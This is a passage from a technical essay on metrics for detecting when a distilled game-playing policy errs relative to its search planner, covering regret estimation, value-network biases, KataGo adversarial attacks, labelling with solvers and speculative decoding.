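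These intervals are probably too narrow. The formula assumes independent simulations, but each simulation in a tree search depends on the earlier ones, and an action's average shifts as the search finds better replies. The spread of values across repeated searches is more reliable if the searches contain some randomness. For a quick estimate, KataGo reports a win rate and a lower confidence bound for each move, as listed in docs.rs' *katago-analysis 0.1.2*, and the difference between them gives a margin of error.

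Ross and Bagnell write the lemma for the whole policy as the number of steps, T, times the average regret at a randomly chosen step, which gives the total loss. One can therefore estimate the loss by letting the policy play many episodes and measuring regret at one random step in each. Suppose 400 games of 40 moves give an average regret of 0.008, with a standard deviation of 0.05 across states. The standard error of the average is 0.0025. Multiplying the average and its error by 40 gives an estimated loss of 0.32 per game, with an interval from 0.12 to 0.52. A small error in the average regret per move can thus leave the loss per game very uncertain, and halving the width of the interval takes four times as many games.

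The lemma also lets us check the estimated loss by playing complete games. If the policy and the planner each play a few hundred games against the same opponent, the difference between their average results should roughly match the estimate. If it doesn't, either the search values are wrong or the opponent plays differently from the one the search assumes.

### Units change the ranking

Many programs don't report values on the 0-to-1 scale used so far. Stockfish uses centipawns, and KataGo reports a score lead in points alongside the win rate. Regret in these units can rank the same errors in a different order.

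Suppose an advantage of x centipawns corresponds to a win probability of 1/(1 + exp(−0.004x)), where 0.004 is an invented but plausible slope.

| Error | Loss in centipawns | Loss in win probability |
|---|---|---|
| From 0 to −100 | 100 | 0.099 |
| From +800 to +700 | 100 | 0.018 |
| From +800 to +500 | 300 | 0.080 |

The last error is three times as serious as the first when measured in centipawns, but slightly less serious when measured by win probability, because the win probability curve flattens once one side is clearly ahead. The same happens in Go, where a player leading by 30 points can safely give up five of them, while a one-point mistake in a close endgame can decide the game.

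Win probability is the natural unit when only the result matters, and regrets measured in it add up to lost wins. But it can hide a policy's habit of giving away material in won positions. The policy will show almost no regret for this, since the lemma's values assume that the planner finishes the game, and a strong planner can win with a smaller lead. If the policy later fails to win, the regret appears at that point. Reporting the loss in points or centipawns as well can reveal the habit earlier.

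If the task rewards the size of the win, score is the right primary unit for regret. The unit should also match what the planner maximises. A search that rewards both winning and score may choose an action with a slightly lower win rate, and regret measured in win rate alone would then be negative.

Converting centipawns to win probabilities requires a curve fitted to actual results. In *Time Spent Thinking in Online Chess Reflects the Value of Computation*, Russek, Acosta-Kane and colleagues (2025) used logistic regression to fit one curve to online games between people, and another for positions where Stockfish had found a forced mate. They used only five- and ten-minute games that ended in checkmate, and only positions where both players had more than a minute left. These curves describe how often those players win from a given position. A strong planner would win more reliably from the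 same advantage, so its curve should be steeper, and fitting one to the planner's own games is better.

### Regret and thinking time in online chess

Russek and colleagues needed the conversion because they were measuring something very close to greedy regret. They wanted to know whether people think longer in positions where thinking helps more. Their data covered 519 million moves from 12.49 million games played on the website Lichess in 2019, under 11 time limits. They left out the opening and the late stages of long games.

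For each position, they ran Stockfish at depth 1, which barely looks ahead, and noted its preferred move. They then used searches to depth 15 to score this move and the best move they could find. The difference between the two scores is the benefit of computation:

benefit = value of the best move − value of the depth-1 move

This is greedy regret, with the shallow search as the reactive policy. One of their examples resembles position B. At depth 1, Stockfish takes a pawn with its queen. The deeper search finds that the opponent can then sacrifice a rook and force checkmate, so it offers an exchange of queens instead.

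Stockfish's pruning sometimes makes it miss the best move, so the researchers collected the preferred moves from every depth up to 16, scored each at depth 15 and took the highest score. The depth-1 move is always in this set, so the benefit cannot be negative. Small benefits may therefore partly reflect the maximisation bias described above.

At every time limit, players spent longer on moves with a larger benefit. In one-minute games, they spent about 0.67 seconds more on a move when the benefit was 0.4 than when it was zero. In ten-minute games, the difference was about 6.7 seconds. Both differences are only about 1% of the starting time, even though a benefit of 0.4 is larger than the 0.30 at stake in position B. Thinking time rose most steeply at small benefits and levelled off at larger ones. Within individual games, the rank correlation between benefit and thinking time was roughly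 0.1 to 0.2. It was higher for stronger players, though the researchers call the difference modest.

The relationship is weak partly because players can't know how much thinking will help until they have done it. Russek and colleagues therefore also calculated an expected benefit. They modelled the value of each of the five moves ranked highest at depth 1 as a normal distribution centred on the move's depth-1 score, with a spread equal to the difference between its scores at depths 1 and 15. The expected benefit is high when these distributions overlap, because any of several moves might then turn out to be best. It predicted thinking times better than the actual benefit did. Even when the actual benefit was zero, players thought longer if the expected benefit was high.

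Like a chess player, a monitor can calculate regret only after a search, so it can't use regret to decide whether to run that search. It needs a prediction that takes little compute, and the expected benefit in this study doesn't quite qualify because its spread comes from the deep search. Russek and colleagues suggest that future models could learn to predict this error from features of the position.

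The study has other limits. The researchers treated depth-15 evaluations as the truth, and a shallow engine search is only a rough stand-in for a person's first impression, though the results held up when they replaced the shallow search with a network trained to imitate weaker human players. Thinking time also shows only that people respond to something related to regret, not how accurately a search measures the regret of a distilled policy.

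### Training a policy on action values

If regret is what matters, one could train the policy to minimise it instead of copying the planner's visit counts. Soemers and colleagues tried this in 2019. They wanted to extract understandable strategies from board-game programs, and visit counts were a poor target for this because a policy trained on them also learns to imitate the search's exploration.

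Their objective is based on a game in which the policy makes one decision and MCTS makes all the others. The expected value of that decision is Σ P(a) Q(a), where P(a) is the policy's probability of choosing action a and Q(a) is the search's value for it. The highest Q in a state doesn't depend on the policy, so raising this average lowers sampled regret by the same amount. Training needs the search's value for every legal action, so the program stores these values instead of the visit counts.

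Across various two-player board games, the resulting policies were at least as strong as policies trained on visits, and in some games significantly stronger. They also concentrated their probability on fewer actions. The policies simply added up weighted features of each move, so the result may not carry over to large networks.

The objective averages over states that MCTS reaches, while the lemma averages over states that the policy reaches. Soemers and colleagues chose the MCTS states so that the policy wouldn't learn to avoid a good line of play merely because it would handle the later positions badly. But a policy that has to play alone may be right to avoid such lines.

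Training on values has a further weakness, which they observed in the game of Yavalath. A player wins by making a line of four but loses by making a line of three first. Their program often discovered features that detect a losing three before one that detects a winning four. Since a line of four also contains a line of three, the policy had already learned to give the winning move almost no probability. The new feature then had very little effect, because the size of each training update is proportional to the action's current probability.

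Training on values and training on visits can correct the policy at very different rates. As an invented example, suppose the policy gives a winning action, with value 1, a probability of 0.001, the policy's average value in the state is 0.40, and the search puts 90% of its visits on the winning action. Training on values pushes up that action's score (the network's output before the softmax) with a strength of 0.001 × (1 − 0.40), or 0.0006. Training on visits pushes it up with a strength of 0.90 − 0.001, or 0.899. Minimising regret directly would therefore hardly correct the policy in this state, even though its regret there is 0.60.

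Later methods, such as those of Danihelka and colleagues and Oren and colleagues, avoid this problem by training the network to match an improved policy computed from the action values. This pushes the network strongly towards a neglected action whenever the target gives that action a high probability. However, the training again minimises a divergence, so a lower training loss doesn't necessarily mean lower regret, which still has to be measured separately.

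## When the planner's own values are wrong

All three metrics compare the policy with the planner's answer. Random errors in that answer shrink as the search gets longer, but errors from a systematic bias in the value network may not, and they can distort all three metrics at once.

In AlphaZero-style programs, the policy and the value estimate are two outputs, or heads, of one network and share most of its layers. If those layers miss some feature of a position, both heads can be wrong in the same direction. Training reinforces this because when the value head overrates an action, the search visits that action more, and the policy head learns to reproduce the visits.

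Positions D and E are two more invented examples, again with a budget of about 800 simulations. This time the table includes each action's true value.

| Position | Action | Policy prior | Planner's value | True value | Visit share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | d1 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.96 |
| D | d2 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.04 |
| E | e1 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.35 |
| E | e2 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.65 |

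In position D, the policy and the planner both choose d1, which usually loses. Mismatch and greedy regret are both zero, and the divergence is only 0.11 nats, compared with 0.90 in position B. Yet playing d1 loses 0.40, which is more than the policy's mistake loses in B.

In position E, the policy chooses the right action, but the value head underrates it, so the planner switches to e2. The top actions therefore differ, the divergence is 0.48 nats, and the estimated regret is 0.10. A monitor that responded to the disagreement by using the planner's action would lower the expected outcome from 0.60 to 0.50.

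More simulations correct such errors only if they reach the end of the game or positions that the network evaluates properly.

### A weakness that survived ten million visits

The best evidence of a shared error comes from KataGo. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave et al., 2022) describes an adversary, a second program trained solely to beat a fixed copy of KataGo. The adversary could query KataGo's network during its own search but otherwise only played legal moves, and it found two weaknesses.

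One was that KataGo's policy sometimes passed too early, which let the adversary end the game while it was ahead on points. Without search, KataGo lost 99.9% of games this way. With 8 visits per move, it lost 88% if the adversary simulated KataGo's search exactly and 15% if it modelled only KataGo's policy. According to *Pass attack*, a page on the project's website, even a small amount of search stops the attack. The three metrics should detect a fault like this, because the planner rejects the pass that the policy would play.

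The other weakness is that KataGo misjudges whether a large group of stones is safe when the group forms a loop, which lets the adversary eventually capture it. A version of KataGo patched against early passing lost all 1,048 games without search and 95.7% of games with 4,096 visits per move, which is already enough for superhuman play. The unpatched version still lost 72% of games with 10 million visits per move. The adversary otherwise plays poorly and loses to amateurs.

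*Game analysis*, another page on the site, lists five games with positions where even a billion visits failed to find the correct move. The earlier test for unsettled states, which repeats each search with 4 and 16 times the budget, could easily classify such a position as settled. Wang and colleagues didn't measure how often KataGo's policy and search disagreed in these games, but if both miss the correct move, comparing them can't show what the policy loses by missing it.

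The planner's values did give another kind of warning. In one game, KataGo estimated its chance of winning at 91% on move 248 and below 1% on its next turn. The estimate was above 99% at move 254, below 1% at move 266, 99% at move 268 and below 1% again at move 272, just before the adversary captured the group. Accurate values would jump like this only if the players kept making decisive mistakes. Logging the change in value from turn to turn takes no extra search and can expose an error that the metrics miss. But the warning may come too late. In another game on the same page, KataGo could no longer save its group after move 189, but the game continued for another 109 moves.

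### What the defences achieved

KataGo's developer responded by starting a small share of self-play games from positions with the looping groups, 0.08% from December 2022 and later a few tenths of a percent. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) found that the retrained program never lost to the original adversary, but that new adversaries could still beat it.

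One adversary won 65% of games against KataGo's December 2023 network at 4,096 visits. *Beyond the Board*, a summary by the research organisation FAR.AI, reports that its win rate was 27% at 65,536 visits. KataGo's developer added positions from this attack to the training data, but a new adversary then won 56% of games against the May 2024 network at 65,536 visits. Another adversary exploited an unrelated fault, in which KataGo gives away two stones for no benefit. It won 91% of games at 512 visits but did less well against longer searches.

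Tseng and colleagues also tried nine rounds of alternating attack and defence. The final network beat all the earlier adversaries, but the last adversary, trained with about a quarter of the defender's compute, still won 42% of games against it at 65,536 visits. An adversary trained from an earlier starting point won 81% at 512 visits and only 4% at 4,096. So a longer search repairs some faults, and comparing it with a short one can reveal those faults.

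In their third defence, Tseng and colleagues replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which combines information from small neighbourhoods of the board, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly. They trained the transformer only on its own games. An adversary fine-tuned against it still won 78% of games at 65,536 visits, again by capturing looping groups. Even the original adversary, which had never played the transformer, won 2.5% of games at 512 visits. They concluded that the convolutional design did not cause the weakness, and they suspect self-play training, in which a program only plays opponents that choose moves the same way it does.

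### Policy-value misalignment

The mismatch in Position E, where the policy is right and the value is wrong, also occurs in real programs. Grupen and colleagues found noughts-and-crosses positions in which AlphaZero's policy chose a winning move while its value head predicted defeat. The training loss does not require the policy and value head to be consistent. The value errors were largest in positions the program had rarely or never visited in training.

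To measure the inconsistency, Grupen and colleagues turn the value head into a policy of its own. They apply the network to the position after each legal move and set

π_v(a) ∝ exp(v(position after a))

where v runs from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win. Policy-value misalignment is then KL(π ‖ π_v), with π as the visit distribution. They used noughts and crosses, a 4×4 version of it, and Connect Four, all of which are solved, so the true value of a position is available for comparison. As noted earlier, search hid the faulty values in ordinary noughts and crosses.

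To remedy this, they have the program sometimes pick its self-play move from π_v instead of the visit counts, which exposes it to the consequences of its own value estimates. For each position, they also add to the training data the rotated, reflected or colour-swapped copy whose value estimate differs most from the original's.

In 4×4 noughts and crosses, this cut average misalignment by 76%, from 1.41 to 0.327 nats, and average value error by 55%, from 2.63 to 1.20. (The error is squared, so its maximum is 4.) In Connect Four, the reductions were 56.5% and 45%. But these averages cover only endgame positions that Grupen and colleagues collected because ordinary AlphaZero evaluated them badly, so almost any change to the network might look good. Across all legal positions in ordinary noughts and crosses, a fairer test, misalignment fell by about half.

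The measure also has a floor that depends on the position. Since v stays between −1 and 1, π_v can favour a winning move over a losing one by a factor of at most e², or about 7.4. If one of ten moves wins and the other nine lose, a perfect value head gives the winning move a probability of only 0.45. A search that puts all its visits on that move then has a misalignment of 0.80 nats, although both the search and the value head are correct. The measure is therefore useful for comparing networks on the same positions, but a fixed alarm level would make little sense.

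If we replace the visit distribution with the policy prior, we can compare the two heads without any search. A large difference in position E would suggest that at least one head is wrong, though not which one. In position D, the heads share the error, so this comparison doesn't reveal it either.

### Values learned from a planner's data

Planners for robots often have no exact rules to search with, so they learn a world model, a network that predicts the next state and reward. TD-MPC2, a leading system of this kind, compares action sequences a few steps long using MPPI, the sampling planner described earlier. It scores each sequence by adding the predicted rewards to a learned value for the final state. A separate policy network generates some of the sequences and learns to choose actions that have high values under the learned value function.

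The value function learns from recorded steps by moving Q(s, a) towards

r + γ · Q(s′, the policy's action in s′)

where a is the action the planner took in state s, r is the reward, s′ is the next state, and γ, slightly below 1, discounts later rewards. The planner gathers the data, so the system only observes what happens after the planner's actions. But the update needs a value for the policy's action in s′. If the planner rarely takes that action, no observation corrects its value, and any error passes into Q(s, a). The policy meanwhile seeks out actions with high values, including those whose values are too high.

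*TD-M(PC)²* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a world of six states, two of which end the episode. The value function overrates one of these final states. A planner that starts on the left looks one step ahead, always takes the better route and never visits the overrated state, so the error remains. When it later starts on the right, the error leads it to the worse ending. A policy that simply followed the values would have gone to the overrated state immediately, and the low reward there would have corrected the estimate.

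They then compared TD-MPC2's value estimates with the average return from 100 episodes played by its policy. The estimates were too high by 15% in a task with four action dimensions and by 231% in one with 36, where they were about 3.3 times the true value. In two humanoid tasks with 61 dimensions, they were too high by 746% and 2,159%. Their fix, which penalises the policy for choosing actions the planner would be unlikely to take, greatly improved performance on the humanoid tasks.

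These figures concern the policy's returns, but the values can also overestimate the planner's. Chang, Henaff and colleagues (2026) found this in *The Surprising Difficulty of Search in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* when they let a planner choose actions for MR.Q, an algorithm that normally acts without search. Overestimation appeared in nearly every task, and performance fell in 16 of 17. A poor world model doesn't explain the drop, because MR.Q's was about as accurate as that of TD-MPC2, which usually benefits from planning.

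Chang and colleagues reduced the overestimation by training ten value functions and using the lowest estimate. On humanoid tasks with hands, their system scored 0.58 on a normalised scale, compared with 0.31 for MR.Q and 0.38 for MR.Q with only a planner added. Cutting the ten value functions to two lowered the score by 0.40.

They also show that a planner can fail with a perfect model and perfect values. Suppose each state offers ten actions, only one of which leads towards the reward, while the rest end in a state worth nothing. A planner that tries 1,000 random sequences of three actions has a 63% chance of finding a useful one. With sequences of ten actions, the chance is one in ten million. A planner that finds nothing gives every sequence it tried a value of zero, so the estimated regret among them is zero as well. (Practical planners reduce this problem by including the policy's suggestions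 among the sequences.)

### Large disagreements and unreliable regret

Regret depends on the value of the policy's action, and these systems have little data on that action. Suppose the planner's action is worth 100 and the policy's 40, but the value function overestimates the policy's action by 231%, at about 132. The estimated regret is then about −32 instead of 60. If the planner instead chose its action because the value function overestimates it, the estimated regret is too high.

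There is some theory to suggest that the problem gets worse as the two policies move apart. Cheng, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling World-Model Reinforcement Learning Through Diffusion Policy Optimization*, compare one round of value updates based on the search policy with one based on the policy behind the training data. The two sets of updated values differ by at most

γ · (largest value) · √(2 · KL)

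where KL is the largest divergence of the search policy from the other policy in any state. With γ at 0.99, a divergence of 0.02 nats allows a difference of about 20% of the largest value, and a divergence of 0.5 nats allows 99%.

This upper bound on the error depends on the single worst state, so it doesn't prove that regret estimates get steadily worse as divergence grows. But together with the measured overestimation, it is a good reason to expect that regret may be least reliable where the policy and the planner disagree most, which is also where a monitor is most likely to raise an alarm. A high regret in such a state should prompt a closer check before anyone reports it as a measured loss.

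The spread among several value functions' estimates for the same action is worth logging. In *Beyond Policy Alignment*, Boyalakuntla, Liu and Boularias (2026) subtract a penalty from the planner's final value that grows with this spread. They describe the spread as a proxy for uncertainty, not a calibrated estimate of the error. Their system, which includes two other changes, raised the average return from 98 to 387 on a difficult balancing task but lowered it from 852 to 658 on running. The spread can also be small when the estimates are wrong, because value functions trained on the same data can make the same error.

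### Using an independent evaluator

An independent evaluator is a second, separately trained program that scores the positions reached by the policy's action and the planner's action. Its usefulness depends on how much its errors overlap with the planner's. If each misses 5% of serious errors, both miss 0.25% of them when their misses are unrelated and 5% when their misses are identical.

The transformer experiment suggests that separate weights, separate data and a different architecture are not enough when the training method is the same. A better evaluator would be one that was not trained by that method. In Go, for example, human experts can recognise the danger to a looping group well before KataGo does. Other options are a conventional engine with hand-written evaluation rules and, for small games, an exact solver.

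The evaluator should also score a random sample of states where the policy and the planner agree. Otherwise it would never score position D, which none of the metrics flags. For each sampled state, the evaluator has to search for the action it rates highest and compare that action with the shared choice, because scoring the shared choice alone wouldn't reveal a better alternative.

### Comparing values with results

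Results provide evidence that doesn't depend on any network. Tsai, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Regret-Guided Search Control for Efficient Learning in AlphaZero*, use them to find positions that a program has not yet mastered. Once a game has ended with result z, they calculate for the position at step t

R(t) = 1/(T − t) · Σ (V(i) − z)²

where V(i) is the search's value for the move played at step i, T is the last step, and the sum runs from t to T. They call this regret, but it measures evaluation error and doesn't compare two actions. A program that plays the best move in a lost position can still have a high R if it believed it was winning.

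Their program stores the positions with the highest R and starts some of its self-play games from them. It also considers positions that appeared only in the search tree. These have no game result, so another network ranks them. Across 9×9 Go, 10×10 Othello and 11×11 Hex, this method averaged 77 Elo above AlphaZero and 89 above a method that restarts from stored positions at random. When applied to an already strong 9×9 Go network, further training with the method raised the win rate against KataGo from 69.3% to 78.2%. On their project page, Tsai and colleagues report 70.2% for ordinary AlphaZero training and 69.2% for random restarts. The R of the stored positions fell as training went on, so the method seems to find errors that the program can correct.

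A single game can't show whether the planner's value is correct, because even a correct value doesn't predict each result. Monitoring therefore needs the squared difference between value and result, averaged over many games. If results are scored 0 or 1, a correct value of 0.70 gives an average of 0.21. In position D, where the planner's value is 0.70 but the true value is 0.10, the average would be 0.45.

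A better test groups positions with similar predicted values and compares the prediction with the share of games won. If the predicted value is 0.70, 400 positions from separate games should produce about 280 wins, give or take 18, so 240 wins would clearly indicate overestimation. To test the planner's own values, the planner should finish these games itself. Averaging can still hide rare errors. If 1% of the positions were like D, the win rate would fall by only 0.006, so it helps to group positions by type as well.

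More seriously, self-play results may support the mistaken values, because if both sides misjudge looping groups, neither will attack them on purpose. The games therefore need to include different opponents, ideally one trained to beat this program. Training Wang and colleagues' adversary against looping groups took less than 14% of the compute used to train KataGo, and training the one that exploited early passing took 0.13%.

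### Consistency under symmetry

A position on a square Go board has the same value after any rotation or reflection, which gives eight equivalent versions. If the network's values for these versions differ by more than the tolerance, at least one value is wrong by more than half the tolerance. The check takes eight network evaluations and needs no search, game result or second network. Swapping the colours and the player to move gives another comparison, as long as the rules treat both players alike.

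Passing this test is weak evidence that a value is right, because a network can give all eight versions the same wrong value. KataGo averages its policy over board symmetries by default, according to Wang and colleagues, but it still had the weakness with looping groups. Many tasks also have fewer symmetries than Go. In chess, pawns move in only one direction, so most rotations of the board change the position's value.

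### The planner's objective

KataGo's early passes were errors only because of the scoring rules. The adversary had left weak stones in areas that KataGo surrounded, and KataGo could easily have captured them. Under the computer rules KataGo was trained and configured to use, those areas didn't count as its territory while the stones remained. Human players usually agree to remove such stones at the end of a game, and under that convention the same pass could have secured a win.

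The metrics take their scoring rule from the planner. If that rule is wrong, the policy can still match the planner perfectly, and both a second evaluator trained on the rule and results scored by it can confirm the planner's values. This can happen with a robot whose reward counts speed but ignores the objects it breaks. Agreement with a planner doesn't show that its objective is right, so people have to look at what the system did and judge whether that is what they wanted.

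## Testing which metric separates real errors from harmless ties

A good metric for escalation raises most of its alarms where the policy's action is much worse than an available alternative, and few where the actions are nearly tied. How well each metric does this depends on the policy, the planner and the task, so a team has to test the metrics on its own system, with labels that show which disagreements are real errors.

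### The test, step by step

1. Let the policy play alone and take one or two states from each episode.
2. Choose the tolerance and write it down before looking at any results. Otherwise it is tempting to pick the value at which a favoured metric looks best.
3. Run the deployed planner in each state and record all three metrics.
4. Estimate the true loss from the policy's action by a separate method, such as an exact solver, repeated play-outs or a reference search, and give each estimate a 95% interval.
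5. Label the state a real error if the whole interval lies above the tolerance, and harmless if the whole interval lies at or below it. Put every other state in a separate unsettled class.
6. Rank the states by each metric and set the thresholds so that every metric flags the same number of states.
7. Compute precision, recall and missed value for each metric.

Precision is the share of flagged states that are real errors, and recall is the share of real errors that the metric flags. Missed value is the total loss in unflagged states divided by the number of states tested. It includes losses below the tolerance, since these also add up over an episode.

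Suppose a test has 1,800 settled states, 90 of them real errors, and a metric flags 180 states, including 60 of the errors. Its precision is 33% and its recall is 67%. If the 30 errors it misses lose 0.03 each on average, they add 0.0005 to the missed value per decision, or 0.02 over a 40-move game. If they lose 0.30 each, they add 0.20 per game, even though precision and recall are unchanged.

The metrics should be compared at equal alarm rates because a metric can get perfect recall by flagging every state. Top-action mismatch has no threshold to adjust, so its alarm rate is fixed. If the policy and planner choose different top actions in 12% of states, the simplest approach is to set the thresholds of the other two metrics so that they also flag 12%. To compare all three at 5%, one can flag a random subset of the mismatches.

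Real errors may be rare. If they make up 0.4% of states, a random sample of 2,000 contains about eight, which is too few to compare metrics. A more efficient approach is to label every state that at least one metric flags, plus a random one in twenty of the unflagged states. Each error found among the unflagged states then counts as twenty.

### Labels from solvers and play-outs

An exact solver gives the best labels. In a game that can only end in a win, draw or loss, it also removes the need for a tolerance, because an action either keeps the best possible result or loses at least half a point.

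Play-outs from both actions, as described in the section on regret, are the next best option. In position B, 100 games per action would measure the loss to within about 0.13, which is enough to show that a loss of 0.30 exceeds a tolerance of 0.02. In position A, it would take nearly 20,000 games per action to show that a loss of 0.01 is below the same tolerance. One can therefore start with 100 games per action everywhere and play more only where the result is unclear. (Each extra check gives luck another chance to produce a false label, so there should be few checks, with wider intervals.)

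Many near-ties will still be unsettled when the budget runs out. Excluding them would overstate the precision of top-action mismatch, because its false alarms are concentrated in those states. It is fairer to compute precision twice, counting unsettled states first as harmless and then as real errors. If the two calculations rank the metrics differently, the labels aren't good enough to choose a metric.

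A reference search is the easiest method but the least independent, since it normally uses the same network as the planner under test.

### Verdicts on the five invented positions

The table shows each metric after 800 simulations if the policy always plays its top action. The alarm thresholds are 0.4 nats for divergence and 0.02 for regret. We assume the planner's values are correct in positions A, B and C. Positions D and E are the two from the previous section where the planner's values are wrong.

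| Position | True loss | Top actions differ | Prior-visit divergence | Estimated regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.01 | alarm | 0.075, no alarm | 0.01, no alarm |
| B | 0.30 | alarm | 0.90, alarm | 0.30, alarm |
| C | 0 | no alarm | 0.84, alarm | 0, no alarm |
| D | 0.40 | no alarm | 0.11, no alarm | 0, no alarm |
| E | 0 | alarm | 0.48, alarm | 0.10, alarm |

Top-action mismatch typically raises false alarms in near-ties like A. Divergence typically raises them where the policy is right but uncertain, as in C, and may also raise them in near-ties if the search is much longer. Regret avoids both kinds of false alarm but repeats the planner's mistakes, so it raises a false alarm in E and misses the large loss in D. The other two metrics also miss the loss in D. If the policy samples its actions, C becomes a real error with a loss of 0.28, which divergence correctly flags and mismatch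 misses.

Positions D and E also show why labels from the same planner favour regret. By the planner's own values, the real errors are B and E. Estimated regret flags exactly those two, so its precision and recall are both 100%. This will happen in any test where the label and the metric come from the same search, because they are the same number. By the true losses, the real errors are B and D. Regret flags B correctly and E wrongly, and it misses D, which accounts for 0.40 of the 0.70 lost in B and D.

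Labelling with a new, longer search removes some of this advantage, because the two searches make different random errors. But both searches still share any bias in the value network. Better labels come from a solver, from games played to the end, or from an independent evaluator of the kind described in the previous section. If a team can only get such labels for a few hundred states, it can compare regret's scores under both sets of labels on those states to see how much the planner's labels inflate them.

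### Chess endgames with exact labels

Endgame tablebases list the correct result of every chess position with up to seven pieces. In a master's thesis, Haque (2021) used them to check the moves of Leela Chess Zero. A move counted as a mistake only if it turned a win into a draw or loss, or a draw into a loss, so a slower win was not a mistake. The test included only positions where the choice of move could change the result.

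One endgame, with a king and a pawn on each side, had 4.73 million such positions. The strong network made 20,884 mistakes without search, 423 with 400 simulations, 129 with 800 and 52 with 1,600.

Haque's error counts give a lower limit on the recall of top-action mismatch, although Haque did not measure how often the policy and the search disagreed. If the policy's move spoils the result and the search's move doesn't, the two moves must differ. The 400-simulation search made 423 mistakes, so it disagreed with the policy in at least 20,461 of the 20,884 positions where the policy was wrong, a recall of at least about 98%. In a sample of positions with king, queen and rook against king and queen, the error rate was 1.857% for the policy and 0.086% for the same search, which puts recall at 95% or more. Precision is unknown because nobody counted the harmless mismatches.

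These results also show that labels from a longer search can be wrong. Haque lists 17 positions from the pawn endgame in which the policy was right and the searches with 400, 800 and 1,600 simulations were all wrong. These are a third of the 52 positions that the longest search got wrong. If that search had supplied the labels, all 17 would have counted as policy errors. They would hardly affect an average that includes more than 20,000 real errors, but they could mislead someone who examined individual alarms.

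Running the search longer may not settle such cases quickly. In one position with queen and rook against queen, the policy chose a winning move, and the search agreed for its first 36 simulations. The search then preferred drawing moves until it had run about 80,000 simulations. The earlier test for unsettled states would have flagged this position, but only because the search happened to switch from one drawing move to another between 800 and 12,800 simulations.

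### Go endgames with exact labels

In *Analysing KataGo*, Husna and Müller (2025) did a similar study of Go at the University of Alberta. They used endgame puzzles in which safe stones divide the board into small, independent areas. An exact solver analyses each area and combines the results to find the optimal moves. The test positions were 22 published puzzles, 22 versions modified to suit the solver, 126 positions from perfectly played continuations, and 371 derived from simplified versions of one large puzzle. Husna and Müller tested a weak and a strong KataGo network, averaging the results of five runs.

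| Positions | Weak policy | Weak, 100 visits | Strong policy | Strong, 100 visits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original puzzles | 40.0% | 43.6% | 58.2% | 73.6% |
| Modified puzzles | 35.5% | 40.9% | 61.8% | 77.3% |
| Perfect games | 78.4% | 84.0% | 94.3% | 98.3% |
| Simplified puzzle | 95.8% | 97.4% | 99.6% | 99.7% |

Each percentage is the share of positions in which KataGo chose an optimal move. The last two sets are easier partly because many of their positions have four to ten winning moves, while the puzzles have only one or two.

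Husna and Müller then doubled the search budget ten times, up to 102,400 visits. With the weak network, accuracy rose steadily but reached only about 60% on the original and modified puzzles. With the strong network, accuracy rose at first and then fell. In one puzzle, KataGo began choosing one of the four winning moves at around 1,600 visits, then switched to a losing move in longer searches. It gave winning and losing moves similarly high values, so a regret estimate would not have distinguished them. In another puzzle, nearly all visits beyond 25,600 went to a losing move. A long KataGo search is therefore a poor source of labels for positions like these.

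The lower limit on recall is also much weaker here than in chess. On the original puzzles, the strong policy was wrong in 9.2 positions on average and the 100-visit search in 5.8, so the search must have disagreed with the policy in at least 3.4 of the 9.2 positions, or 37%. On the perfect games, the same calculation gives 69%. The true recall could be higher, because the policy and the search may have chosen different losing moves.

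Another part of the study indicates roughly how many mismatches are harmless. In Go endgame theory, the incentive of a move measures how much it improves the position. Husna and Müller selected positions where one incentive was better than all the others. A move with this incentive is always optimal, but other moves may lead to an equally good result.

In 345 positions of this kind from the simplified puzzle, the strong policy chose a move with the best incentive only 72.8% of the time, but all its moves were optimal. Flagging every move without the best incentive would have raised about 93 false alarms. In 125 positions from the perfect games, the same metric would have raised 22 alarms, about 9 of them for real errors, giving 42% precision and 100% recall. These figures compare the policy with a perfect player. KataGo's search often missed the best incentive too, so precision could be quite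 different when the policy is compared with the search.

### Judging tokens by correctness

More evidence, by analogy, comes from speculative decoding in language models. A small, fast model drafts several tokens (words or pieces of words), and a large target model checks them all in one pass. Under exact matching, the target accepts the draft up to the first token that differs from its own choice. The draft model resembles a reactive policy, and the target resembles the planner. However, the target is also a network that maps text to probabilities, and unlike a search planner, it doesn't simulate what follows from each token.

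*Judge Decoding* (Bachmann, Anagnostidis et al., 2025) tested whether better drafts get more tokens accepted. GPT-4o, then a strong OpenAI model, answered chat, maths and programming questions, and the answers were checked against Llama-405B, then Meta's largest model. Although the answers were good, Llama-405B accepted only about two tokens on average before the first rejection. It also rejected many tokens in human-written Wikipedia summaries. Exact matching evidently measured how closely the wording resembled Llama-405B's own, which is a poor guide to quality.

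They then trained a judge. They collected 500 questions, each with a correct and a wrong answer, and marked the errors in the wrong answers by hand. The judge is a single linear layer with 16,400 parameters. It reads the target's internal representation of a token and predicts whether the token is correct. The system accepts a token if either the judge or the ordinary check accepts it.

With the judge, Llama-405B accepted far more of GPT-4o's tokens. In a more practical setting, where an 8-billion-parameter Llama model wrote the drafts, the average number of accepted tokens rose from 6.3 to 19.7, with almost no loss of accuracy on the benchmarks. Accepting any token among the target's five most probable gave accuracy hardly better than the small model's own. Top-k agreement also accepted many serious errors in the chess puzzles described earlier.

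The judge was less reliable on unfamiliar tasks. When Bachmann and colleagues removed all programming examples from its training data, accuracy on a programming benchmark fell from 86.6% to 80.4%. The small model alone scored 71.3%. A learned test for real errors therefore needs labels from the kinds of states it will be used on.

*R2R* (Fu, Ge and colleagues, 2025) measured how many mismatches matter by comparing two DeepSeek reasoning models, with 1.5 billion and 32 billion parameters, on 7.6 million tokens written by the larger one. Wherever the smaller model preferred a different token, the larger model continued the sentence from both tokens, and a third model judged whether the meaning or reasoning had changed. The two models differed on 10.8% of tokens, and the difference mattered on 4.9% of all tokens. Exact mismatch therefore had a precision of about 46%, ranging from 42% in maths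 to 48% in general question answering.

As a check on the labels, the larger model replaced the smaller one's choice only where the difference mattered. The combined system solved 16 of 17 competition maths problems that the larger model could solve alone. However, all the tokens came from the larger model's answers. A small model writing alone would reach different states, where the share of harmless mismatches could be higher or lower.

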